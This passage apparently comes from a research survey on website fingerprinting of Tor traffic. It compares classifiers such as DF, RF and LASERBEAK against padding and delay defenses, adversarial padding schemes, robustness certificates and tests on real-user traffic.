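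| Classifier | Pretraining | None | WTF-PAD | FRONT | RegulaTor | Tamaraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF | No | 82 | 51 | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| NetCLR | Yes | 81 | 49 | 25 | 9 | 7 |
| TraVerse | Yes | 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RF | No | 84 | 69 | 63 | 30 | 6 |
| SCSM | Yes | 91 | 77 | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A shortage of training examples reduces accuracy far more when traffic is obfuscated. With 900 traces per site in the 2023 comparison, DF reached 77% accuracy under FRONT and RF reached 93%. With ten traces per site, they score 24% and 63% under FRONT, but 82% and 84% on clean traffic. RF's smaller loss fits the earlier evidence that inputs based on time slots need fewer examples.

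SCSM averages 42.5% over the eight kinds of obfuscation in the test, and RF averages 40.4%. SCSM leads by 9 points under WTF-PAD and by 2 to 4 points under TrafficSliver's three splitting schemes. Its pretraining on fragments of traces may have prepared it for incomplete traffic. RF, which is trained from scratch, does slightly better under FRONT and RegulaTor. Pretraining on clean traffic seems to help most when the obfuscated traffic is still similar to some of the pretraining data.

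SCSM's lead over RF can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the two also differ in network and input. On clean traffic, Deng and colleagues found that training SCSM's own network from scratch lowered its F1 score over six changes of location, date and browser from 92.2% to 88.8%. Removing SCSM's varied window lengths from training and testing instead lowered the score to 85.4%, so they contributed more than pretraining did on that traffic. Pretraining mattered more on traffic from real Tor users, where the share of traces with the right site among the top three guesses fell from 79.3% to 65.1% without it. There is no such comparison for obfuscated traffic.

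NetCLR's pretraining gave it almost no advantage over DF, even with so few labels. NetCLR had done worse in the 2025 comparison, where Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on one day's traffic and updated them 270 days later with ten traces per site. RF reached 81%, DF 59%, Triplet Fingerprinting 49% and NetCLR 22%. But NetCLR had averaged 55% over the later dates without any update. An update should not make a classifier so much worse, so the 22% may reflect poorly chosen training settings more than the method itself.

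### Language models and shortcuts

TraVerse, a 2026 classifier, starts from a language model already trained on text. It converts a trace's burst sizes to text, then trains the model to fill in missing pieces of unlabeled traffic. A small classifier on top learns to identify the sites.

Deng and colleagues found that TraVerse did well on traffic similar to its pretraining data. After pretraining on page loads through a guard in Chicago, it averaged 90% on the same sites through guards in four other cities. On DF's recordings, which cover different sites at a different time, its F1 score dropped to 32%, and obfuscation brought its average down to 4%. If the observer trains only the small classifier on the obfuscated examples, the language model underneath can't adjust to the new patterns, which may explain part of the drop. These measurements come from a competitor, and TraVerse's designers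 might have adapted it better.

Poor transfer also fits a wider criticism of pretrained traffic models. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes shortcuts, which are signals that predict the label in one dataset without reflecting the real difference between classes. For example, a TCP timestamp option may identify a mobile app in one set of recordings and become useless once devices randomize it or turn it off. Timing can also become a shortcut if it depends on how the researchers recorded the traffic.

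How researchers split their data can hide the problem. If they assign individual packets to training and test sets at random, packets from one connection end up in both, and the model can recognize the connection instead of the application, as *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) explains. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites work in which such splits inflated accuracy and pretrained representations were weak. The paper also questions whether encrypted traffic has the kind of context that makes predicting missing words so useful for training language models. It suggests that contrastive learning may still work where context is weak. SCSM's advantage over TraVerse fits that idea but doesn't prove it, since the two also differ in input and network.

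Only part of this criticism applies to Tor. Website-fingerprinting classifiers receive no packet headers, and researchers divide their data by whole page loads. The classifiers can still use timing that reflects the recording conditions as a shortcut.

To check whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, researchers may alter a header field in the test traffic and see whether accuracy falls. *Shortcut in Generalization* points out that accuracy may fall just because the altered input differs from the training input. The same ambiguity affects tests of clean-trained classifiers on padded traffic, such as the one in which LASERBEAK scored 3% under FRONT. Only retraining shows how much information the altered traffic still contains.

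### Obfuscation that changes with every connection

An observer can train a classifier with full knowledge of the obfuscation only if it can copy the scheme. Senders can use a different scheme for every connection, so that no training example has exactly the obfuscation that the classifier faces.

*Maybenot* (2023) is a framework that runs obfuscation as small probabilistic state machines. For example, a machine might wait in state A until the client sends a packet, then move to state B with probability 0.4. In B, it picks a random waiting time between 0 and 100 milliseconds, sends a dummy packet when the time is up and returns to A. Other machines can delay packets. Maybenot's second version added counters and better control of timing, which allow more complicated behavior.

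Such machines already had a history on Tor. Pulls (2020), in *Towards Effective and Efficient Padding Machines for Tor*, had developed Interspace with a simulator, genetic programming and manual tuning. He called for more work on machines defined by probabilities. Interspace randomizes some settings of a fixed design, whereas Pulls and colleagues generate the machines themselves at random:

1. A program builds a random machine with three or four states, random transitions between them and random waiting times.
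2. It simulates the machine on 15 or 16 recorded page loads, with round-trip delays between 50 and 500 milliseconds.
3. It keeps the machine only if the cost falls within set limits. For the padding-only version, the client must send between 60% and 260% more traffic and the other end between 36% and 240% more, with no deliberate delay.
4. It combines one or two of the surviving machines at each end of the connection.

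If the search leaves 1,000 machines for each end, there are 1,000 ways to choose one and 499,500 ways to choose two, or 500,500 options per end. That gives about 250 billion combinations, most of which stay within the cost limits.

The table gives the highest accuracy, in percent, that any of five classifiers reached against each scheme. The classifiers were DF, RF, LASERBEAK, a simplified LASERBEAK, and DF with LASERBEAK's richer input and improved training. Overheads are for a network without a bottleneck.

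| Scheme | Extra data | Extra time | Standard training | Fresh obfuscation, unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 96 | 97 |
| FRONT | 73 | 0 | 91 | 96 |
| Interspace | 56 | 0 | 88 | 96 |
| Per-connection, padding only | 59 | 0 | 75 | 94 |
| RegulaTor | 90 | 8 | 66 | 78 |
| Per-connection, padding and delay | 98 | 68 | 26 | 78 |
| Tamaraw | 129 | 73 | 33 | 45 |

When the classifier has only standard training, schemes that change with every connection protect better than others with similar overhead. Most of that advantage disappears when the observer has fresh examples and unlimited training. The padding-only version then lowers the observer's score by about 4 points, and the version with delays protects no better than RegulaTor, which delays traffic far less.

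The observer doesn't need the exact machines that a user draws, because anyone who can run the generator can draw similar ones and train on those. Pulls and colleagues compare their schemes to encryption keys, with a public method and a secret draw. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong key reveals nothing about a message, while a classifier can learn traffic patterns that all the random machines leave intact. Keeping the generator's settings secret might help, but the observer had them in the experiment.

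The choice of classifier also matters more here than under other schemes. Against the version with delays, after unlimited training, RF reached 24% and DF 29%, while the simplified LASERBEAK reached 78%. Pulls and colleagues credit LASERBEAK's design, particularly its attention layers, which relate distant parts of a trace, but the simplified version, which lacks those layers, did better than the full one without a bottleneck. DF with the richer input and improved training reached 70%, so these changes account for most of the gap there.

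Training on random machines can help the observer. When Pulls and colleagues trained LASERBEAK on the padding-only version, it scored 93% on Interspace and 88% on Break-Pad, neither of which was in its training, and 91% on clean traffic. The copy trained on clean traffic scored only 1% or 2% on the two padding schemes. Varied training traffic thus prepares the observer for some schemes it does not know, but the copy trained on random padding reached only 34% on FRONT, 44% on RegulaTor and 1% on Tamaraw.

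A defense can also protect less well when its settings were tuned on different traffic. Pulls and colleagues tuned their schemes on recordings of 95 sites, then reused the settings on recordings of 100 home pages. RF's accuracy under RegulaTor rose from 66% to 94%. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 26% to 56% against per-connection obfuscation with delays, and from 33% to 38% against Tamaraw. The new recordings are easier to classify, with 100 traces of a single page per site instead of 20 traces of each of ten pages, but that should affect all the schemes. RegulaTor's larger loss probably comes from surge rates that fit the first set of pages but not the second.

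## Obfuscation aimed at a particular classifier, and certified robustness

Most of the schemes described so far choose their dummy packets and delays without using a classifier. A sender can instead train a classifier, find which changes to the traffic cause the most errors, and make only those. This can cause errors with much less extra data than FRONT or WTF-PAD needs, at least until the observer retrains. Other researchers have tried to help the observer by looking for certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's output can't change while the alterations to a trace stay within a set limit.

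### Finding a model's weak points

The usual tool is the gradient, which measures how much a model's error would change if each number in its input rose slightly. In one of the simplest methods, the change to an input x is

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ loss)

so every number moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction makes the error larger.

With traffic, the sender can't always follow the gradient. Suppose a classifier gives a trace the score 2a − b, where a is the number of outgoing packets in one time slot and b the number of incoming packets in another, and recognizes the site if the score is above zero. A visit with a = 5 and b = 8 scores 2. Removing two outgoing packets would lower the score to −2, but those packets carry real data, so the sender can only add packets. Adding three incoming dummy packets lowers the score to −1.

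If the sender always adds three dummies there, the observer can learn to subtract them and use 2a − (b − 3), which gives 2 again. If the sender adds a random number from 0 to 6, the observer can only subtract the average, and some visits remain ambiguous.

The sender also doesn't know which classifier the observer uses, so dummies chosen to fool one model need to fool others too. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2020) tested this by choosing dummies against DF and applying them to AWF, the older direction-only network. On traces that both networks had classified correctly before any dummies were added, AWF made 31% as many mistakes as DF with 100 dummies per trace, and 86% as many with 500.

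### Planning for an observer who retrains

In *Mockingbird*, Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019) first applied a standard method from image research to Tor traffic. The method cut DF's accuracy from 98% to 3% when DF had trained on clean traffic, but DF reached 97% after they retrained it on the altered traces. They concluded that the observer has "the advantage of going second", because the observer can design and train a classifier after the sender has published the scheme.

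Mockingbird is designed to be harder to learn because it depends less on the model and more on chance. It picks random traces from other sites, takes the one closest to the user's trace as a target, and lengthens the user's bursts step by step to resemble it. If the user's bursts are 2, 10, 1 and 4 packets and the target's are 4, 6, 3 and 10, one step at the paper's setting gives about 3.3, 10, 2.3 and 7.9. The burst of 10 stays the same because shrinking it would mean dropping real packets. The process ends when the sender's own classifier has less than 1% confidence in the right site. If the trace stops changing before then, Mockingbird picks a new target.

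Against Mockingbird, the retrained DF classifier reached 42% accuracy and Var-CNN reached 35% when the targets came from sites that the sender's classifier knew. With targets from other sites, DF reached 58% and Var-CNN 62%. Mockingbird added 58% more data. On the same recordings, WTF-PAD added 64% and left DF at 86% and Var-CNN at 90%. But the observer had only about 200 training traces per site and used only packet directions. Given two guesses, the better classifier found the right site up to 72% of the time.

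Mockingbird also needs the complete burst sequence before the page loads, so the sender would have to work from a database of earlier visits. In *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) tested this approach by calculating Mockingbird's changes on one trace and applying them to another trace of the same site. The classifier was wrong only 18% of the time on average.

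### Choosing dummies before the page loads

Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for changes that work on almost any trace. Their scheme, which later papers call Blanket, trains a small neural network to turn a random number into a list of positions and directions for dummy packets. Training applies these lists to many recorded traces and adjusts the network to increase the target classifier's error. A separate step keeps the altered traces physically possible, for instance by shifting every later packet when a dummy is inserted. It also caps the average and spread of added delays and can make them resemble ordinary network jitter.

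Blanket made classifiers trained on clean traffic misclassify most traces. DF was wrong on 92% of traces with 500 dummies per trace, and on 96% with 1,000. Var-CNN was wrong on 97% when Blanket added delays with a standard deviation of only 20 milliseconds.

Nasr and colleagues report that 500 dummies add 11% overhead. This is 500 divided by 4,500, so it seems to apply to a trace that fills DF's whole input of 5,000 cells. Most of DF's recordings are shorter, and on a page of 2,000 cells the same dummies add 25%. When Shen and colleagues ran the padding-only version in 2023, it added 85% overhead.

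Dolos, the scheme by Shan and colleagues, also calculates its dummies in advance but ties them to a secret that only the user knows. It uses the secret to choose a target for each website from a pool of 400,000 other sites, excluding those most similar to the real site. Dolos then searches for a patch, a sequence of dummies that makes a neural network's internal representation of the page resemble that of the target. Finding a patch takes 19 seconds on a graphics processor and 43 on an ordinary processor, so the client has to do it before the visit.

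During the visit, Dolos cuts the patch into groups of ten dummies. With 30% extra data, it places each group at a random point within about 33 real packets and reverses the direction of a random fifth of the dummies. These random choices are meant to stop an observer from spotting and deleting the same patch on every visit. When Shan and colleagues left out the reversals, an observer who looked for repeated sequences in 100 visits succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 5% with them.

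### After the observer retrains

Blanket's effect depends heavily on how the observer responds. Shen and colleagues generated Blanket traffic aimed at each of four classifiers, then retrained each classifier on the traffic aimed at it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | No obfuscation | Blanket, dummies only | Blanket, dummies and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF | 98.4 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
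| Tik-Tok | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Var-CNN | 98.9 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| RF | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

Blanket's first version added 85% more data, and its second added 47% more data and 23% more loading time, but no classifier lost more than half a point.

Nasr and colleagues found that 500 dummies cut DF's accuracy from 92% to 8%, and that retraining raised it only to 24%. Shan and colleagues reported a much larger recovery, with retraining cutting Blanket's protection from 92% to 16%, which means the classifier was right 84% of the time. But their comparison table uses the figure from Nasr and colleagues because they couldn't get the original code.

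One possible explanation is that the tests let different sides adapt last. Nasr and colleagues may have calculated new dummies against the retrained model, while Shen and colleagues let the observer train on the traffic the sender would produce. Nasr and colleagues also argued that Blanket would be hard to learn because different random numbers give different dummies. The 2023 result suggests that these variations had enough in common for a network to learn to ignore them.

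Dolos tries to stop an observer from adapting to its padding by making the padding depend on a user's secret, which an observer with a copy of the program still lacks. With 30% extra data, DF and Var-CNN misclassified at least 94% of traces when the observer had trained them on Dolos traffic made with a different secret. Training on many secrets at once helped the observer slightly, lowering Var-CNN's error rate to 87%. Longer training on freshly drawn secrets might help more, as longer training on fresh padding did against the randomly generated padding that Pulls and colleagues tested.

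Dolos hides which site a user visits, but it doesn't make the sites' traces look alike. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can still group traces by site without knowing which site each group belongs to. An observer who identified the site for a few visits by other means could presumably label the other traces in those groups until the user changed the secret. Shan and colleagues also assumed that the observer uses only packet directions, and they left timing to later work.

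Dummy packets chosen to fool a classifier that uses packet directions may do little against one that uses packet counts per time slot. Shen and colleagues tested Random Break Bursts, which finds the parts of a trace that most affect DF's predictions and inserts packets there in the opposite direction. It increased data by 43% and loading time by 14%, but RF still reached 97.6% accuracy and Var-CNN 86.4%.

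The next table compares classifier accuracy before and after retraining, for schemes aimed at a particular classifier and for ordinary schemes. The last three rows are the LASERBEAK results by Pulls and colleagues, and the Blanket row combines tests by Nasr and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues. Because the results come from different studies, only large differences mean much.

| Obfuscation | Classifier | Trained on clean traffic | Retrained |
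|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image method | DF | 3% | 97% |
| Blanket | DF | 8% | 98% |
| FRONT | LASERBEAK | 3% | 96% |
| RegulaTor | LASERBEAK | 2% | 73% |
| Tamaraw | LASERBEAK | 1% | 39% |

*Adversarial Pre-Padding* (2025) reports that padding aimed at transformer-based traffic classifiers cut their accuracy from 99% to as low as 26%. Such a drop alone is little evidence of lasting protection, because every scheme in the table greatly reduces accuracy before the classifier is retrained. Retraining restores almost all the lost accuracy when the dummy packets only exploit patterns specific to one model. It restores much less under RegulaTor and Tamaraw, which even out the sending rate, because this reduces the differences between sites that any classifier can use. Delays alone are not enough, since Blanket's second version also delayed packets but did not have this effect.

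### Imitating other sites' informative slots

Shen and colleagues proposed a scheme that exploits a classifier's weaknesses and also delays packets. They use class activation mapping, which scores how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output, to find the time slots that most influence RF. Each run of important slots becomes a short template of packet counts. When a user loads a page, the client and a cooperating relay reshape the traffic to follow randomly chosen templates from another site.

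Suppose a template calls for 10 packets in the current slot. The scheme accepts anything from 8 to 13, which saves dummies and delays:

- If 9 real packets are waiting, it sends all 9.
- If 20 are waiting, it sends 10 and holds the other 10 for later slots.
- If 4 are waiting, it sends them with 6 dummies.

When no new packets arrive and only a few are waiting, the scheme sends those in small random numbers without following a template, so the sender doesn't need to know the rest of the page in advance. Shen and colleagues ran it only in simulation.

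It limited RF's accuracy to 52.6% and Var-CNN's to 27.7%, while increasing data by 73% and loading time by 14%. Those accuracies are 15 and 20 points lower, respectively, than under RegulaTor, which adds slightly more data but less delay.

Shen and colleagues call the scheme preliminary because they didn't consider an observer who adapts to it. They presumably retrained RF and Var-CNN on the altered traffic, as in their other tests, but nobody had designed or tuned a classifier for it. The templates come from RF, so a network that relies on other slots or on the gaps between packets might do better. Fresh examples and longer training could also raise the 52.6%, as they raised LASERBEAK's accuracy against RegulaTor.

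### Certificates from random noise

Tamaraw caps the accuracy of every classifier, which protects the sender. A robustness certificate covers one trained classifier and one trace, and it benefits whoever runs the classifier, such as a company trying to detect malware.

The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which *RAB* (2020) credits to Cohen and colleagues. Applied to RF's packet counts, it would work as follows:

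1. Make many copies of the trace's matrix and add random noise to every count, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each copy and take the most common answer.
3. Estimate pA, the probability of that answer, and pB, the probability of the runner-up. To be safe, use a low estimate for pA and a high one for pB.
4. Calculate the radius within which the answer can't change.

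The radius is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The distance between two traces is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to their counts. The guarantee works because two nearby traces produce noisy copies that largely overlap, so the votes can't shift much.

With noise of 10 packets per slot and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 5 × (1.2816 + 1.2816), or 12.82. Adding one dummy packet to each of 164 slots moves the trace by √164, or 12.81, which is just within the radius. With 165 slots, the distance is 12.85 and the guarantee no longer holds. Putting several dummies in the same slot moves the trace further, since two packets in one slot add four to the sum of squares, so the certificate never covers more than 164 dummies. Moving a packet from one slot to another lowers one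 count and raises another, so it moves the trace as far as adding two dummies in separate slots.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius, because the observer can't show from a small sample that pA is close to 1. If 200 out of 200 copies agree, the observer can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.966, which caps the radius at about 1.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the cap rises to about 3.2σ.

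A classifier may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates based on 200 copies with the results of actual attacks. The measured robustness was higher than the certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap exists because the measured figure leaves out samples that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

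### Certificates for traffic

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature, which suits pixels but not inputs that mix features such as a connection's duration and its packet count. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each feature its own amount of noise. It trains the noise so that the noisy samples fall close to the boundary where the classifier changes its answer, then adjusts the noise's overall scale to get the largest average radius.

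Suppose the noise is 0.5 seconds for duration and 20 packets for packet count, and the shared radius is 1.28. The certificate then allows a change of up to 0.64 seconds or about 25 packets, but not both in full, because the two changes share one limit.

Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three systems for detecting malicious traffic. They report certified accuracy, the share of samples classified correctly with a radius above a given size, and the average radius, which counts wrong answers as zero. On traffic including the Mirai botnet, the average radius for the Kitsune detector was 0.42 with BARS and 0.20 with ordinary smoothing. For the ACID classifier on normal traffic, the averages were 0.48 and 0.31. More noisy copies helped here too, raising the average radius for BARS on the ACID traffic from 0.31 with 1,000 copies to 0.48 with 10,000.

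BARS certifies against changes in a flow's features, not against inserted or delayed packets directly. Inserting one packet can change the count, the duration and the average gap together, and the guarantee holds only if the combined change stays within the certified radius. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used Blanket's method to disguise botnet traffic as normal, allowing each feature to change by up to 0.4. The average radius for that botnet class was 0.51. If every feature had that radius, changing two of them by 0.4 would move the sample by 0.57, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

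However, the disguised samples had unusually small radii. By flagging samples with a radius below a preset threshold, BARS caught all of the disguised botnet traffic, and 95% of its alarms were correct. With ordinary smoothing, the same approach caught 84% of that traffic, and 69% of the alarms were correct.

Robustness to inserted packets is harder to certify for classifiers that take a packet sequence as input. In the five-packet trace used earlier to explain the TAM, the outgoing dummy packet at 5 milliseconds moves the direction sequence by a distance of 3.6 but the TAM by only 1. In a long trace, one early dummy packet can move the direction sequence beyond any realistic certified radius.

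*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was designed for this problem. It treats longer packets and delays as additions to existing numbers, and inserted dummies as a separate, discrete change. The noisy copies include both kinds of change, so one guarantee covers a sender who combines them. Yan and colleagues tested it with six classifiers, two datasets and three kinds of attack, including Blanket, and report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods gave. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since derived a general certificate for inputs that mix discrete and continuous values.

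### Certified limits and real padding

Certificates for insertion can use random deletion instead of noise, as in RS-Del, one of the methods Yan and colleagues used for comparison. The method deletes each packet with probability d before classifying what remains. If a sender adds k dummies, the method deletes all of them with probability dᵏ, leaving what looks like a thinned copy of the original trace. The original answer therefore keeps at least pA × dᵏ of the votes, and it remains the majority if this is more than half. With pA = 0.95 and d = 0.99, the guarantee covers up to 63 dummies, but the classifier receives only one packet in a hundred on average.

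The next table applies both calculations to a page of 2,000 packets. The distance is for the certificate's best case, in which every dummy is in a different slot. The noise column shows the σ needed to cover that distance with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The last column shows the average number of real packets that would remain if random deletion had to cover the same dummies with pA = 0.95.

| Scheme | Extra data | Dummies | Smallest distance | Noise needed per slot | Real packets left after deletion |
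|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolos | 30% | 600 | 24.5 | 19 | 2.1 |
| WTF-PAD | 63% | 1,260 | 35.5 | 28 | 1.0 |
| FRONT | 103% | 2,060 | 45.4 | 35 | 0.6 |

If the page takes 30 seconds to load, each of its counts averages about 1.5 packets, so noise of 19 to 35 packets would hide almost everything that distinguishes one site from another, and a classifier could hardly keep a probability of 0.9. Random deletion would not work either, because nobody can identify a page from one or two packets. The earlier radius of 12.8 covers at most 164 dummies, or 8% extra data, and only if the classifier still works with noise of 10 packets per slot.

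RF still reached 93% accuracy under FRONT after retraining. A certificate has to hold for the worst possible placement of dummy packets, while FRONT places them at random without knowing the classifier. Retraining also lets the observer learn what FRONT's padding usually looks like. Certificates are more useful against small, deliberate changes, such as a few extra packets that malware sends to make its traffic look normal.

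## Tests on real networks

Traces can change even when no one is trying to disguise them, because users connect from different distances, relays get busier, and websites update their pages. Most of the experiments described so far avoided these changes by training and testing on one set of recordings, and RF usually performed best. The classifiers rank differently in tests on other networks, at later dates, and with real users' traffic.

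### Learning from real users' visits

In *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso carried out the first large evaluation with traffic from real Tor users. Their observer runs an exit relay, where it can see the domain each circuit visits, and trains a classifier on traces labeled with those domains. It then applies the classifier at a guard, where it knows the user's address but not the destination. Accuracy was above 95% when the observer monitored five popular sites. According to Deng and colleagues, it fell below 80% with 25 sites.

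Training at the exit makes the task harder. The exit relay learns only the domain, so a news site's home page, articles and search results all carry the same label. The exit also records packets at different times, and sometimes in a different order, than the guard does. *CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) cites one estimate that this lowers accuracy by 5% to 18% and another that puts the loss at 17% for the median site and 93% for the worst. Shadbeh and colleagues add that some sites in the 2022 experiment had as few as ten training traces. They suspect that the labels and the shortage of examples hurt accuracy more than the change of position, because Jansen and two co-authors corrected for the position by simulation in 2023 and still got a median F1 score of only 0.35.

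*A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2026) describes GTT23, a collection of more than 13 million traces from real users, recorded at exit relays. In their 2025 comparison of eleven classifiers, Deng and colleagues chose 100 monitored sites from GTT23, with about 100 training traces each, and added 5,000 unmonitored traces. They tested on 100 more visits to each monitored site and 20,000 visits to unmonitored sites that were not in the training data.

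Precision was low, between 24.0% and 50.3%, even when monitored and unmonitored visits were equally common (r = 1). When unmonitored visits were five times as common (r = 5), the best classifier reached 36.3%. Var-CNN led in both cases, followed by NetCLR and DF. All three take packet sequences as input, while RF takes packet counts.

Var-CNN's two figures also indicate what kind of mistakes it made. If both come from Wang's formula for r-precision and the same alarm threshold, then for every 100 correct alarms Var-CNN put the wrong monitored label on about 80 visits and raised about 19 false alarms on unmonitored visits for each unit of r. Precision is then 100/(100 + 80 + 19), or 50%, at r = 1 and 100/(100 + 80 + 96), or 36%, at r = 5. Without any unmonitored visits, it would have been only about 56%. So Var-CNN's main problem was telling the monitored sites apart, as one would expect if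 100 training traces had to represent many different pages of a site.

### Scripted visits against a real background

Shadbeh and colleagues argue that an observer can avoid the disadvantage of training at the exit by loading the monitored pages itself, recording them at its own guard and labeling each page exactly. The observer then needs real users' traffic only as the background of unmonitored visits, which requires no labels.

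The researchers ran a guard in Canada for more than a year before the recordings, so that ordinary clients would choose it. For real users, the guard logged each cell's time, direction and circuit number, but no addresses or contents, and the researchers did not try to identify the sites users visited. They monitored 103 pages from sites ranked just below the 10,000 most popular, so that real users would rarely visit one. Any such visit would have counted as a false alarm and made the classifiers look slightly worse than they are.

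The researchers' own clients in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom loaded each page at least 200 times. The researchers removed the cells that set up and closed each circuit, and the pauses that occurred when their script shut down the browser, because a classifier could have used these to recognize scripted visits. They also discarded circuits of fewer than 200 cells, most of which had never carried a page. The full dataset, including the later Conflux recordings, contains more than 800,000 traces.

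The table gives F1 scores at r = 10. The first column uses the laboratory recordings on which Sirinam and Juarez tested DF. In the second, the classifiers were trained on the Australian client's page loads and tested on the Canadian client's, with background traffic from a month later. The third combines both clients' page loads in training and testing.

| Classifier | Laboratory recordings | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada | Trained and tested on both |
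|---|---|---|---|
| k-FP | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| DF | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| RF | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Holmes | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

RF is the best classifier in the laboratory but nearly useless on an unfamiliar network, while the performance of DF, which has the simplest input of the four neural networks, hardly changes. Training on both networks restores every classifier's performance, so RF and Holmes can tell these pages apart but had learned traffic patterns specific to loading them from Australia.

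DF's success against real background traffic doesn't depend much on the guard's ability to separate circuits. Its F1 score fell only from 0.94 to 0.92 when traffic was grouped by time instead of circuit number, as an internet provider would have to group it. DF also needed few training traces. With 70 per page, it detected 90% of monitored visits at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 94% with 200 per page. But six of the 103 pages never reached a recall of 0.75.

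With recall held at 0.90, increasing the unmonitored (background) training traces from 2,000 to 20,000 cut DF's false-positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2%, which raised precision at r = 100 from 53% to 80%. At r = 1000, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would still limit precision to about 31%, so most of this observer's alarms for rarely visited pages would be false.

These results are much better than those on GTT23, mainly because the task is easier. Scripts loaded the same pages in training and testing, whereas the GTT23 visits came from people who might open any page on a site.

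### Why a different delay defeats packet counts

The Australian client was farther from the guard, so its replies took longer to arrive. If the guard forwards the start of a page and the browser immediately requests an image, the request reaches the guard 68 milliseconds later from Canada, in the second of RF's 44-millisecond slots, but 223 milliseconds later from Australia, in the sixth. A page load involves many such exchanges, so the delay accumulates. After ten in a row, the Australian trace is 1.55 seconds, or 35 slots, behind the Canadian one.

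This explains why longer slots help RF so little. When Shadbeh and colleagues lengthened RF's slots from 44 to 150 milliseconds, its recall rose from about 0.01 to 0.18. It peaked at 0.19 with 300-millisecond slots, while DF's recall was about 0.94. A slot longer than one round trip absorbs the first delay, but not ten delays added together. DF's input doesn't change with packet timing if the packets stay in the same order.

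The researchers then trained each classifier on page loads from both clients and added a random delay to every gap between cells in the monitored test traces. Delays of up to 20 milliseconds average 10 milliseconds per cell, so they lengthen a trace of 5,000 cells by about 50 seconds. The researchers cut traces off at 45 seconds.

| Classifier | Effect of delays up to 20 ms on recall |
|---|---|
| DF | Falls by 0.03 |
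| Tik-Tok | Falls by 0.06 |
| Holmes | 0.96 to 0.79 |
| RF | 0.98 to 0.31 |
| k-FP | Falls to about 0.30 |

DF's small loss comes from the cells that the cutoff removed. Tik-Tok's input includes exact times, but it loses little, probably because the sign of each entry still gives the direction. Holmes holds up much better here than it did between Australia and Canada. This time it was trained on both networks, which may have made it more tolerant of some variation in timing.

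An experiment with more locations suggests that RF tolerates moderate differences but fails abruptly when they grow larger. In *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift* (February 2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on page loads of 102 sites from a client in Singapore and tested them on loads from five countries. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Classifier | Singapore | Japan | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
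|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF | 76 | 69 | 64 | 47 | 50 |
| Tik-Tok | 81 | 75 | 75 | 51 | 50 |
| Var-CNN | 79 | 74 | 73 | 46 | 47 |
| RF | 89 | 87 | 83 | 21 | 17 |

RF is the best of the four in the first three countries and by far the worst in the last two. The measured difference from Singapore's traffic was about four times as large for Germany and the United Kingdom as for the United States. RF's advantage therefore holds only when the networks are similar enough.

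DF also loses more than a third of its score in Europe, although the move from Australia to Canada barely affected it. The two experiments used different pages, recorded traffic in different places and began with different DF scores, so the cause isn't clear. The European connections may have changed the order of packets as well as their timing, since a request and a reply that cross on the way can reach the recording point in either order.

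### Older training data

Websites also change over time, and RF handles this better than DF. Shadbeh and colleagues trained classifiers on traffic from their British client and tested them on traffic the same client recorded two and six months later. The results are again F1 scores at r = 10.

| Classifier | At the start | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-FP | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
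| DF | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| RF | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Holmes | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

As a classifier ages, most of its new errors are missed visits rather than false alarms. Over six months, RF's recall fell from 0.96 to 0.67 and its precision from 0.99 to 0.86.

RF also led in the 2025 comparison by Deng and colleagues. They trained the classifiers on one day's traffic and tested them on several later dates, up to 480 days afterwards. RF averaged 69% accuracy and DF averaged 52%. In the 2026 paper by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, which seems to use the same long-running collection, RF had an F1 score of 60% after 270 days and DF had 44%.

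A test outside Tor found the opposite. For *ResAware* (2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues recorded 100 sites in Chrome over five months. After 150 days, Var-CNN had an F1 score of 73%, DF 61% and RF 37%. RF's decline was sudden, from 90% after 30 days to 46% after 60. CountMamba, which also counts packets in time windows, dropped from 88% to 35% over the same period, while DF lost less than 5 points. A hundred websites are unlikely to have changed so much in one month in ways that showed up only in packet counts. A change in the network or the recording setup would explain the drops better, and in that case the test measured network mismatch as well as aging.

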